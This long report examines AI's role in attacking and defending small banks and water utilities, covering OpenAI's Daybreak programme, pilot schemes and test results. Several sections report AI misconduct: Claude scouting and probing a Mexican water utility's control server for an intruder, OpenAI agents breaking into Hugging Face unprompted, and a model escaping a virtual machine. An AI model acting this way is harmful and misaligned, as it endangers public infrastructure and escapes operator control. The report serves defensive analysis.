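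The argument begins with how an attack works. An intruder takes a series of steps, and after each one the computer returns output a model can read, such as an error message or a log. This output shows at once whether the step worked, so the model can adjust the next one. Defenders can use the same reasoning to spot an intrusion or find a flaw first. But an attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to protect every system all the time. If AI makes it easier for both to search for flaws, the attacker can gain more, even if both adopt the tools at the same speed.

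Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At the time, those tokens cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest.

The low end of that range is the most dangerous for small banks. Suppose a thief expects to make $50,000 from breaking into one. If each attempt costs $5,000, the thief needs to succeed more than once in ten attempts to profit, but at $100 an attempt, more than once in 500 is enough. At the lower price, the thief can attack many banks and still make money even if nearly every attempt fails.

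However, the estimate covers only the price of the tokens, not the thief's time or the difficulty of getting stolen money out. It also doesn't show that a $50 attack would work. In a simulated attack on a company's network, even Mythos and GPT-5.5 took over the whole network in only some of their attempts, and a cheaper model would presumably fail more often. But such models have been improving quickly, so the success rate may not stay low.

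Defenders also appear to benefit. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. But Firefox's developers can change their own code, whereas a community bank has to wait for somebody else's patch. Researchers are also reporting more critical flaws across all software, up from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that this partly reflects the growth of the software industry, but it still leaves the bank and its vendors with more patches to install.

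The balance between attackers and defenders depends on who has access to the best tools, the money to run them and a reason to do so. Aldasoro and colleagues want defenders to have frontier models before attackers do, which supports both Anthropic's restricted release and OpenAI's pledge. They also note that when many institutions share a supplier, the one that pays to find a flaw gets only a small part of the benefit. If 500 banks use the same core software, each can hope that another will look for flaws, and perhaps none will. They recommend that authorities and industry coordinate their searches and supervise shared suppliers more closely.

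### What Daybreak can do for a small bank

A community bank could still use Daybreak on the systems it controls, such as its office network, staff accounts and remote connections. A model could help it review login records or decide which patches to install first. The OCC reports that hackers continue to get into banks and their suppliers through known flaws, weak login checks, deceptive emails and stolen passwords. Attackers who get into a bank's office network can steal files or lock up computers without reaching the core processor.

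The bigger gains would probably come from core processors searching their own code for flaws. A bank can't use its own credits to search a processor's code without the processor's consent. The processors are established companies that can buy the AI tools themselves, and one that found and fixed a serious flaw would protect all its client banks at once. Federal examiners already visit the most important processors and could ask whether they have searched their code. No single small bank has the bargaining power to press the question, but ICBA could do so on behalf of thousands of bankers.

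A bank that joins Daybreak also takes on OpenAI as a vendor. Login records and network maps would be valuable to a thief, and after Marquis a careful bank would ask what OpenAI keeps, for how long, and how soon it would report a theft. Aldasoro and colleagues note that AI tools protect a firm best when it also develops its own expertise, which small banks may have trouble doing by March.

Some bankers hope that AI will eventually make banks less dependent on their core processors. Revell argues that business AI licences give community banks a chance to get past the limits their vendors impose. A bank that used AI to write more of its own software would then have code for Daybreak to check, but it would also be responsible for any flaws in that code.

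## An attacker using AI: the Monterrey water utility

In January 2026 an intruder got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, a Mexican metropolitan area of about five million people. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did most of the technical work. It found a possible route from the office computers to the equipment that runs the water system and tried to get through, but failed.

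The utility is far too large to count as a small operator. But its case is unusually well documented, and the intruder used commercial AI models, which a criminal could also use against a small town.

The break-in was part of a campaign against Mexican public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Nine government agencies lost data, including 195 million identities with tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records, according to Live Science. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million identities must include duplicates, companies or people who have died.

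Check Point Research (2026) attributes the campaign to a single operator who wanted money, while Live Science describes a small group. The intruder remains unidentified. The campaign also seems to have continued after it was exposed, because Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, links it to activity in June 2026.

### What the analysts had to work with

Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, recovered a large collection of the intruder's files in late February and published a technical report on 10 April. Gambit asked Dragos, the industrial security firm that had worked in Littleton, to help with the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

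Outsiders had less evidence to examine in an earlier case. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group linked to China had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic had detected the group by monitoring its own service and published no technical traces that others could check. Check Point Research notes that some independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account. In the Mexican case, two outside firms examined the intruder's own tools.

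The files are good evidence of what the models did, but weaker evidence of how much difference they made, because nobody knows how long the same person would have taken without AI. Dragos says Claude cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours, but this is an expert's estimate based on other break-ins.

### What the models did

The intruder had Claude plan the intrusion, write the tools and revise them when they failed. OpenAI's models sorted the data that came back and wrote it up in Spanish. Live Science identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, so part of the operation ran on a model already well behind the most capable models available.

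The main tool Claude built ran to 17,000 lines of code. Another tool it built went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. None of this relied on new techniques, according to Dragos, and much of it was already in public sources.

The intruder does not seem to have set out to attack a water system's controls. After getting into the office network, the intruder asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the office computers and the industrial equipment. Staff can also use the server to monitor and control that equipment. Although nobody had given Claude any background on industrial systems, it identified the server as important, rated it a valuable target and studied the manufacturer's documentation before trying to log in.

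Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the control systems. But the intruder did considerable damage on the office side and copied data from several systems at once.

### More intruders who can find the pumps

Dragos concluded that AI had added speed and industrial knowledge but no new kind of attack. For a small operator, the industrial knowledge may be more worrying. Dragos points out that far more attackers know how to break into office computers than know anything about operational technology. A thief who broke into a small utility to steal billing records might once not have recognized the control system, but can now use an AI model to identify it and suggest a way in.

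Littleton's office and control traffic shared one network when the Chinese hackers broke in, so an intruder using Claude would have faced fewer barriers there than in Monterrey.

More encouragingly, the old protections still worked. Claude correctly identified the server and spent considerable effort trying to get in, but an ordinary login kept it out. Replacing default passwords and separating pumps from office computers therefore better protects a town against intruders with or without AI. Towns may have less time to make these changes, since Claude picked out the server within hours of getting into the network.

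Dragos argues that prevention alone will become less effective as models improve, and that utilities also need to watch their control networks for intruders. Dragos sells that kind of monitoring, but the advice seems to have some merit, because Littleton's managers learned about their intruders from the FBI.

Dragos also said it had not seen attackers use AI that could disrupt infrastructure by itself. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, but Hugging Face doesn't run industrial equipment such as pumps.

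### ZionSiphon, the malware that didn't work

AI performed much worse in another case that alarmed the water industry. On 16 April 2026 the security company Darktrace published an analysis of ZionSiphon, a program apparently meant to poison Israeli water by changing chlorine levels at desalination plants. The code contained political messages supporting Iran, Palestine and Yemen.

Dragos had already examined the program in March and thought the reports greatly overstated the danger. Its *ZionSiphon* describes the program as a poor attempt to produce industrial malware with a language model. The program looked for desalination software that doesn't exist, under names a model had probably made up. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* also found settings files that seemed to be invented. According to DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), a bug stops the program from activating in the places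 it was meant to attack.

Darktrace had also noticed a fault of this kind, and some coverage implied that a small fix would make the malware dangerous. Dragos disagreed because the rest of the code was also full of errors. It estimated that a working version would take months of research and probably a break-in at the target plant.

CyberScoop's article on the dispute, *Dragos*, reports the verdict as "hype" and adds that Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known pieces of malware that can threaten industrial controls. Jimmy Wylie, the Dragos analyst who examined ZionSiphon, also worried about wasted effort. He thought people who protect water plants should spend their limited time on proven groups such as Voltzite, which got into Littleton.

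The two cases probably differ largely because of feedback. In Monterrey, Claude was working inside a real network and could see whether each step had succeeded, the advantage that economists at the Bank for International Settlements described in July. ZionSiphon's author seems to have asked a model to write an attack on a plant that neither had seen. A person with no industrial knowledge would also have struggled to notice that the answers were wrong.

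ZionSiphon has also circulated since 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a model from late 2026 could write. By the summer of 2026 there were signs that AI-written tools for attacking industrial equipment had improved. On 19 August five American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) says that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to make such tools. Water and energy are among the most heavily targeted sectors.

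The agencies thought the attackers were mostly exploring and testing to prepare for doing damage later. The advisory gives no example of a script shutting down a plant, but the agencies treated the scripts as usable tools, which Dragos never did with ZionSiphon.

Brian Proctor, whose company Frenos tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig (2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*) that people who couldn't previously have written an attack script can now get one soon after a flaw becomes public. "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time," he said. On 1 September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported tests showing that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on the kinds of controllers that water utilities use. The tests did not involve attacking a working utility, but they suggest that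 ZionSiphon's failures are a poor guide to newer models.

### Whether the July attackers used AI

No official source says that attackers used AI in the July 2026 attacks on American water systems. The FBI and EPA notice of 30 July does not mention AI. The August advisory on Siemens controllers describes AI-written scripts but does not name an attacker or connect the scripts to the July attacks.

Some press accounts make the connection seem closer than it is. Axios reported that the AI-generated script targeted a device that had "played a key role" in the water attacks. That is true of PLCs in general, but the FBI had seen the July attacks only on Rockwell controllers, and the advisory concerns Siemens controllers.

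CPO Magazine's *CISA* comes closer to an official statement. It summarizes guidance in which the federal cybersecurity agency discussed the July attacks and, according to the magazine, noted that attackers frequently use AI to write scripts for breaking into systems. The remark seems to be about opportunistic attackers in general, rather than a finding about Braham or any other town.

The attackers may well have used AI anyway. Iran-affiliated hackers, the main suspects, had been targeting both Siemens and Rockwell equipment, according to an earlier federal warning that Greig cites, so the same people could be behind the July attacks and the AI-written scripts. AI could also have helped the attackers reach so many places within days.

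The attackers could have managed without AI, since the exposed devices and unchanged passwords that McLaughlin described are easy to exploit. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that attackers once might have had to buy a controller or study its manuals before an attack. Suspected Iranian hackers had been doing that kind of work for years.

On 30 November, Unit 42 published newer research on CyberAv3ngers, the group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that also describes long preparation. ThreatRoundup's summary, *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), reports that the group spent 18 months assembling the means to tamper with several manufacturers' controllers, using more than 65 computers and the same legitimate software engineers use. Its targets included American water utilities. The group did not need a previously unknown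 flaw because the controllers were reachable from the internet.

If this group carried out the July attacks, it already had the expertise that Claude supplied in Monterrey. AI might have sped up its work, but would have helped it less than it helped the Monterrey intruder, who knew nothing about water systems. The attackers' scripts would be the best evidence of whether they used AI, as they were in Mexico.

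The answer would change little about what Braham should fix. But AI increases the number of people who might attempt an attack, so a town can expect less time before someone attacks an exposed controller.

### Models that nobody can switch off

The Monterrey intruder depended on models that ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, so either company could have closed the intruder's account. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately avoids that risk.

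It is harder to establish how much capability such an attacker loses by using an open-weight model. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said these models lag closed ones by only a few months, but his company has an interest in a low estimate because a short lag makes its pledge look more urgent. The British government's test scores for Mythos and GPT-5.5 can't confirm his estimate, because both models are closed. A score for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the same tasks would be much better evidence.

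Hugging Face's use of the earlier GLM-5.2 in July shows that an open-weight model can help experts investigate a serious break-in. The model might still have been unable to carry out the attack, which takes somewhat different skills.

Water utilities would be at risk even if open-weight models lagged much further behind frontier models than Brockman says. The Monterrey intruder used the version of Claude available last winter, at least ten months ago, and an even older OpenAI model. If open-weight models trail by less than ten months, anyone can now download one about as capable as the Claude that found Monterrey's control server. A lag of a few months would be more useful to a software company trying to find an obscure flaw before an attacker does. It does almost nothing to protect a town whose controller still has its factory password, because attackers don't need a frontier model to get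 in.

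## What AI tools can do for a small operator's defence

An operator doesn't need AI to change a controller's factory password, but first has to know that the controller exists and that outsiders can reach it. OpenAI wants Daybreak to help with both finding and fixing such problems. OpenAI divides defensive work into six steps (inventory, discover, validate, assign, remediate and prove), which a defender repeats as systems change.

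### The six steps

OpenAI tried the cycle on its own systems in a security drive involving more than 250 people. *The defender's window is closing*, which the company published in the week of the pledge, describes the method and results. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did much of the work. An agent is a model with access to tools, so it can read files, run programs and work through a long task without a new instruction at every stage.

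| Step | What the model does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Combines records of systems, settings and staff responsibilities into one list, and marks the gaps | Gives the model access to the records |
| Discover | Searches code for flaws, traces routes an attacker could take, and adds reports from other scanners | Chooses which findings to pursue |
| Validate | Tries to trigger each suspected flaw on an isolated copy of the system, and looks for duplicates | Approves new entries in the list of confirmed problems |
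| Assign | Works out who is responsible for the affected system | Settles unclear cases |
| Remediate | Writes a patch and tests it on the copy | Reviews the patch and authorizes its installation |
| Prove | Tests the system again after installation | Checks independently that the fix works |

During validation, OpenAI's agents identified 37% of their findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% on a running copy of the system. After that test, the false alarm rate was 0.81%. The findings they couldn't reproduce were not necessarily wrong, because some tests failed when the copy lacked a component the real system had. OpenAI gives only percentages, not the number of flaws the agents found.

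Codex wrote all the patches, and OpenAI later reversed 0.53% of the fixes. The final checks found that some patches had been added to the code but not yet installed on all the machines. Littleton's contractor had left a similar gap. OpenAI has not fully automated this last step, and it keeps the automatic reopening of failed fixes switched off while it works out how to allow for installation delays.

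Unlike a small operator, OpenAI also has the source code of its own software and engineers who can build a disposable copy of a service for each test. Even so, setting up those copies slowed the validation work, and the company had to begin with a few services it could run repeatedly. A town can't make a disposable copy of its water plant. The nearest equivalent would be a spare controller on a workbench, disconnected from any equipment that could cause a flood.

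### What the newest models can find

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by Britain's government-run AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's models tried to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had considered the likely attacks, had the design reviewed for security and left no deliberate way in. That makes it harder than the institute's tasks with planted flaws, on which GPT-5.5 slightly outscored Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year.

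GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

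For a small operator, this result is mainly evidence of what attackers may soon be able to do. Daybreak Blue leaves Astra's ordinary safeguards in place, so a town couldn't use the model to attack its own network in this way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the result as a warning and urged organizations to reassess their resilience.

Bug-finding tests are closer to a defender's work. SEC-bench Pro measures whether a model can find flaws in complex software and prove they are real. GPT-5.5 scored 63.1% in June, according to OpenAI. The later scores in noze's *GPT-6 Astra* are 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra. If the scores are comparable, a town with Daybreak Blue gets most of the benefit, because Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol.

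The gap between the two models is much wider in reverse engineering, working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of these tasks on the first attempt and Sol solved 55.9%. Utilities seldom have the source code of their control software, so they may want this ability most. noze cautions that the highest cyber scores come from a version of Astra without the safeguards in the customer version.

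Astra has also found previously unreported flaws. It used two of them in an OpenAI test based on recently disclosed vulnerabilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In separate expert-led tests, it escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. A small operator could benefit from such discoveries without using the model, because the browser's developer has to write the fix and the operator only has to install it.

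OpenAI released a newer specialized cyber model on 5 November. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained it to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. Staying within limits would matter a great deal near a water plant's controls, and OpenAI's own agents failed to do so in July. The company has so far reserved its specialized cyber models for Daybreak Red, so few small operators are likely to use this one themselves.

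### From bug reports to accepted patches

OpenAI said in June that the bottleneck in security had moved from finding flaws to patching them. Its best public evidence comes from Patch the Planet, which it runs with the security company Trail of Bits for open-source projects such as Python and the download tool cURL. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each chosen project. The engineer asks the maintainers what worries them, then uses AI models to search for flaws, confirms the findings and writes patches. The maintainers decide which patches to accept.

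Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week, the engineers proposed 64 changes and filed 51 reports, and maintainers accepted 37 patches. A more recent Trail of Bits count across 72 projects lists 2,055 reported issues, 679 patches and 472 acceptances, slightly more than on OpenAI's own page. Maintainers had accepted about 70% of the patches and had yet to decide on the other 207, but only 23% of the reported issues had an accepted fix.

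That 23% probably understates the project's success. The total includes reports that people later closed during triage, as Trail of Bits notes on its list of issues, and a mistaken report doesn't need a patch. Still, two-thirds of the issues had no patch months into the project, even with expert engineers involved.

The engineers' work also makes the results hard to apply to a town that uses a model alone. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, they checked every security issue by hand before sending it to a maintainer because the models produce many false positives. They also reassessed each flaw's severity and removed duplicates. One maintainer said the project found nine new vulnerabilities in four days in software that had been audited the year before. Another said the patches needed only minor tweaks, whereas other AI-written reports almost always misunderstood the software's security.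 Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, but the contrast with unchecked AI reports is believable and suggests that the engineers mattered a lot.

Codex Security, OpenAI's code-scanning product, has far larger totals, with much less human checking. By June it had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Software had classified over 500,000 findings as fixed, and human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 as fixed, according to OpenAI. The company doesn't say how many of these flaws an attacker could have used.

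Some of the open-source work could help utilities indirectly. One of the projects, Zeek, monitors network traffic for signs of trouble. Trail of Bits lists a serious flaw in how Zeek reads DNP3, a protocol that utilities use to communicate with remote equipment. Certain messages could make Zeek use up the computer's memory, which might leave a utility without that monitoring during an attack. The list has no link to a fix. When the maintainers release one, a utility that uses Zeek can install it without applying to OpenAI.

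### Use by small operators so far

Much less evidence comes from small operators themselves. After the July attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance. It says teams were able to review code and settings, validate findings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running.

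OpenAI hasn't named any of these teams or said how much of the credit they used. It also hasn't said how many flaws were found or fixed, so readers can't tell whether its account describes one utility or thirty. Since the offer included technical assistance, OpenAI's own specialists may have done the hardest parts. The mention of settings is encouraging, though, because the July attackers got in through exposed controllers and weak passwords, which a review of settings could catch and a search of code would probably miss.

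The pilot with MS-ISAC should eventually produce better evidence. The Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, announced it on the day of the pledge. It says participants will include state, local, tribal and territorial governments and operators of critical infrastructure, and that they will vary in size, region and level of experience. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the pilot will last six months and include a group of water utilities.

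Participants will use OpenAI's models to find security problems, confirm them and decide which to fix first, with guided training and hands-on help. The centre plans to connect this work to its Critical Security Controls, a standard list of security measures that starts with basics such as knowing what equipment an organization has. It has also promised to publish guidance and lessons for others. The launch statement doesn't include the number of participants, and no results seem to be public yet. If the pilot runs its full six months, the lessons will probably arrive too late to help other operators use their credits by March.

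The pilot's participants are a better match for small operators than the security companies and defence organizations that OpenAI named among Daybreak's early users. In a 2024 survey, 80% of respondents from local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). Tyler Scarlotta, who manages programmes for the centre's members, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have only one technology or security employee, who is busy with daily tasks. MS-ISAC has lost federal support but still has to provide its share of the help.

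It may be hard to tell what the models contribute, because participants get training at the same time. If a town fixes its remote access during the pilot, the model or an expert's advice by phone could be the reason. The centre could make this easier to judge by publishing the hours of human help each participant received. A comparison with towns that got the same help without the model would be even better, but the centre hasn't announced one.

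In a more ambitious project, researchers at Vanderbilt University and the organizers of a volunteer programme for rural water systems want to train AI agents to defend water controls against attacks in real time, McLaughlin reported in August. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental research, is funding the work. Daybreak, by contrast, mainly aims to find weaknesses before an attack.

Such an agent might have detected the July attackers' first change to a controller and cut the connection. But it would have had to act before a person could approve the move, and if it mistook the town's own operator for an intruder, it could lock out the one person able to help. McLaughlin's report gives no test results and no date for use in a working plant.

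### How the work might divide in one town

A hypothetical town of 3,000 people has two water operators. A cellular modem that neither operator knows about exposes a controller at the town's well to the internet. The town hall has an old billing server. An outside vendor runs the control system, which is the software and screens the operators use to watch the tanks and pumps. One operator has access to Daybreak Blue.

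| Step | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Photographs the equipment at each site and collects invoices and phone bills | Operator |
| Inventory | Turns these into a list, and notices a monthly charge for a modem that isn't on it | AI |
| Discover | Matches the controller's model to an FBI warning, and sees that the billing server has missed a year of patches | AI |
| Validate | Checks from outside the town's network whether the controller answers | Operator |
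| Validate | Confirms which version of the control software is running and whether it has a known flaw | Vendor |
| Assign | Drafts a task list, with the modem at the top, and an email to the vendor | AI |
| Assign | Corrects the list and sends the email | Operator |
| Remediate | Puts the pump under manual control, unplugs the modem, then backs up and patches the billing server | Operator |
| Remediate | Installs a secure gateway, sets a new password and patches the control software during a planned stop | Vendor |
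| Prove | Checks again from outside, then starts and stops the pump | Operator |
| Prove | Compares the controller's program with a trusted copy from the vendor | AI |

The AI's tasks all involve reading, comparing or writing, but they would still save time, because an operator who spends the day at the well might never get around to comparing a phone bill with a federal warning. The AI could also miss the modem. If the phone bill went to the vendor instead of the town, the operator's paperwork would contain no record of the modem, and somebody would have to open the cabinet to find it.

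Unplugging the modem protects the town against an attack like Braham's even before the vendor answers the email, but the operators have to drive to the well for every adjustment until the vendor installs the gateway. The vendor's control software is harder to deal with, because the town would need permission to examine it with Daybreak. As with banks' core processors, it would make more sense for the vendor to examine the code once for all its customers.

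A hypothetical community bank that rents its main software from a core processor would have fewer things to fix itself. The AI could compare the bank's staff accounts with its payroll and find the login of someone who had left in March, and a bank employee would close the account. The AI could also rank the missing patches for the office computers by urgency, and the employee would install them. It could read the core processor's security reports and draft questions about anything left out. The core processor would still have to patch its own code, and the bank would have to ask for evidence that it had.

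### Engineers, old equipment and automated changes

Tatyana Bolton told The Register that AI in operational technology is "inevitable", according to the excerpt in Autobound. But she objected that credits don't supply engineers, replace old equipment or make plant operators less wary of automated changes. Axios also raised the staffing problem.

AI security tools still largely depend on skilled engineers. OpenAI had hundreds of people use its tools on its own systems, and Patch the Planet gives each project a specialist for a week. Nobody has shown comparable results from a two-person water department working alone.

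Brockman, OpenAI's president, says that when the company's product fixed his personal website, it changed many settings that he knew only vaguely and wouldn't have known how to configure. He argues that AI can handle the many small problems that people lack the time or expertise to fix. The same should be true for a water operator who understands pumps but has never set up a firewall. The operator could ask the AI what a warning means, whether it applies to the equipment in the cabinet and what to tell the vendor.

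The attack on the Monterrey utility lends this reply some unexpected support. If Claude could point a thief to the control server there, a model can probably explain one to a town clerk. But a failed login did the thief no harm, whereas a clerk who follows a wrong answer may stop the town's water. The clerk would also struggle to notice the mistake beforehand, while Brockman, who has spent his career in software, could presumably tell if a change to his website looked odd.

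A useful experiment would give the same security problems to operators with and without a model, then count the correct fixes, the harmful ones and the hours spent. No one seems to have published such an experiment for water or power, so the claim that AI can guide non-specialists in a plant still rests on evidence from other settings.

Old equipment is a harder problem. CSO Online's *Why your AI strategy stops where the PLC starts* (2026) describes a substation that connected an offshore wind farm to the grid. Its control room had three new dashboards designed for AI and a Windows 7 laptop, unpatched since 2017, taped to the inside of a cabinet. The laptop was the only device in the building that could communicate with the old protection relays, which guard the grid connection.

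The staff presumably knew that the laptop was dangerous, but a model could suggest ways to reduce the danger, such as keeping the laptop off every network and locking the cabinet. Credits can't pay to replace the relays or a pump controller that its manufacturer no longer supports.

Some operators prefer to have less technology to defend. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote technology out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. Daybreak is one more thing for such an operator to learn and maintain. If an hour with a model mostly confirms that the operator should remove a modem, a phone call from a rural water association might be just as useful.

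### Whether a small operator needs a frontier model

Several security experts think the debate about access to the best models matters little for most organizations. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, said companies that panicked over not having Mythos could have run an older model on their code and found plenty of vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. Morgan Adamski of the consulting firm PwC said that with or without access, organizations should concentrate on "the fundamentals", such as limiting who can reach which data and keeping track of known flaws.

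Cheaper tools can sometimes beat a frontier model, even at finding obscure bugs. The security company Aisle, which combines several models with its own software, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in cURL, while Mythos Preview found one. This is a small sample from one program, and Aisle has a product to sell, but it shows that how a model is used can matter as much as which model it is.

Data on real incidents also supports focusing on basic security measures. Axios, citing Verizon's annual study, reported that at least one in five incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and that attackers exploited a vulnerability in about a quarter of those. Even a model that found every flaw in code would have done little about the rest, which must have involved something else, such as a stolen password.

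Zero Energy complicates this argument because Astra got in even though its designers had attended to the fundamentals. The missing security team and the setup error make it unclear how a real network of that quality would fare. But the July victims were far below that standard, and a town would gain more from reaching it than from worrying about an attacker who could get past it. For now, Daybreak Blue's older models are therefore less of a handicap than they seem, and a utility could do much of the same work with another company's cheaper model, or in an afternoon with a checklist.

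### Mistakes in a working plant

OpenAI reports that it reversed 0.53% of fixes to its own software. At that rate, a utility that made 200 changes would have to undo about one. The figure is less reassuring for a utility because OpenAI's engineers can usually restore the previous version quickly, without physical consequences such as an overflow in the meantime. It also can't include harmful changes that nobody noticed.

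An AI model working in a plant might mistakenly close a connection that looked suspicious but carried the readings from a water tower, so that the operators no longer knew the water level. It might also change a setting that looked wrong but that an operator had chosen years ago to suit a worn pump. Even scanning for problems carries some risk, because old controllers can freeze when a scanning program sends them unexpected messages.

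These dangers are a good reason to keep the model away from live controls. Brockman advises beginners to start with a read-only scan and to let a person make every decision at first. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) recommends that buyers find out what data a tool can reach, where a human must approve its actions and how someone will independently verify each fix. A two-person department would need outside help with that verification, most likely from the vendor.

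Approval protects a plant only if the approver understands the change. An operator who gets 40 proposed fixes in unfamiliar language on a busy morning may accept them all. It would be safer to make one change at a time during a planned shutdown, with somebody beside the pump and written instructions for restoring the old setting.

Where a utility runs an AI agent also matters. Many people run agents inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate programs from the real one. When engineers at Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from one, it did so three times. The third time, it found three unknown flaws by itself and combined them. The engineers had told it to escape, so this doesn't show that an agent would do so while checking a town's settings. A utility could still guard against an escape by copying the controller's program onto a separate computer with no connection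 to the plant and running the agent there.

Operators should also be able to run the plant by hand, as Braham's staff did in July, in case a model's mistake stops the pump.

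## Other help offered to small water systems, and how much of it was used

Other organizations had offered small water systems free security help before OpenAI made its pledge, but only a small share of the systems are known to have used it. The best figures come from a training course and a volunteer scheme, which also give some idea of why utilities turn down help or quit partway.

### A free course with a coach

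The Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit that teaches basic security to small organizations, ran a Microsoft-sponsored training pilot with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The organizers hoped to engage up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities over two years. According to the institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, 113 utilities submitted interest forms, 72 began the course and 43 finished it.

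The course covered strong passwords, software updates, deceptive emails and safe file storage. Each utility chose one employee, who needed no background in security, to lead the work. To finish, that person had to list the utility's equipment, write security policies and a plan for responding to an attack, and train the other staff. Utilities could also have a free coach, who met regularly with the lead employee.

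The institute phoned more than 1,000 utilities, but only a handful started the course as a result. Its report attributes 161 interest forms to the calls but gives a total of only 113 for the whole pilot. Industry associations brought in most of the utilities that enrolled and finished. More than half of the utilities they recruited completed the course, compared with a third of the others. This may be because utilities that listen to an association are better organized, but an unexpected call offering free security help also sounds like a scam, which is why Littleton's manager hung up on the FBI.

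The utilities that dropped out didn't explain why. The institute inferred the reasons from a survey that asked what might stop people from acting on the training. Lack of security staff got 26 responses, lack of money 24 and lack of guidance 13. Several utilities had very few staff, and one respondent was "the only employee". The course was meant to take about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer because of staff shortages and scheduling. This is indirect evidence about the dropouts, since the people who answered the survey had found the time to finish.

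The organizers had designed the pilot for smaller systems, but about a third of the participants served more than 10,000 customers. Completion rates were similar across all sizes. The larger systems may have been short of time too.

Utilities with a coach may have been less likely to finish the course than those without, although the institute concluded that coaches greatly improved the chance of finishing. It reports that 76.7% of the utilities with a coach completed the course, against 23.3% of those without. These can't be completion rates, because 60 of the 72 utilities had a coach and 76.7% of 60 is 46, more than the 43 that finished. The percentages fit if 33 of the 43 finishers had a coach and ten didn't. In that case, 55% of the coached utilities finished, compared with ten of the 12 that worked alone, or 83%.

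The institute's numbers don't show that coaching led more utilities to finish the course. Coaching may still have helped, because utilities that declined a coach may already have had someone comfortable with computers. At East Rio Hondo, a rural Texas water supplier with about 9,300 customers, an employee with no security training used the coach and the course materials to teach colleagues, who got better at spotting deceptive emails.

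More than 90% of the 57 survey respondents said they understood the basics better, and a similar share said they were likely to act on the training. The institute did not test whether the utilities became harder to break into.

One of the pilot's more promising ideas came from a wastewater operator in New York, who submitted the course certificate for credit towards renewing a state licence. The state approved the course for four hours of credit. Operators have to spend those hours on training anyway, so the course no longer takes time away from their other work. OpenAI's training for utilities might qualify in the same way.

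### The volunteers of DEF CON Franklin

DEF CON Franklin sends security experts to small utilities for free. The DEF CON hacker conference runs it with the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), whose state affiliates serve more than 31,000 utilities. The program started in November 2024 with six utilities in Utah, Vermont, Indiana and Oregon, according to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's *Cyber volunteer task force aimed at staving off attacks on water utilities* (2024).

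By August 2026, Franklin had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities and was still working with six of those utilities, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Most visits were meant to solve a particular problem, after which the utility could phone the volunteer with questions, so not all of the other 15 had dropped out.

The volunteers changed default passwords and set up multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. They also mapped the utilities' networks, because contractors often install equipment without recording it. Jake Braun, Franklin's founder, said almost none of the utilities had a written plan for responding to an attack.

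In Wilder, Idaho, a town of about 1,500 people, the volunteer David Armstrong met a handful of times with Chelsie Johnson, the superintendent of public works, and suggested improvements. Johnson later showed officials from neighbouring towns how to set up multifactor authentication, so Franklin has helped some people beyond the 21 utilities it counts.

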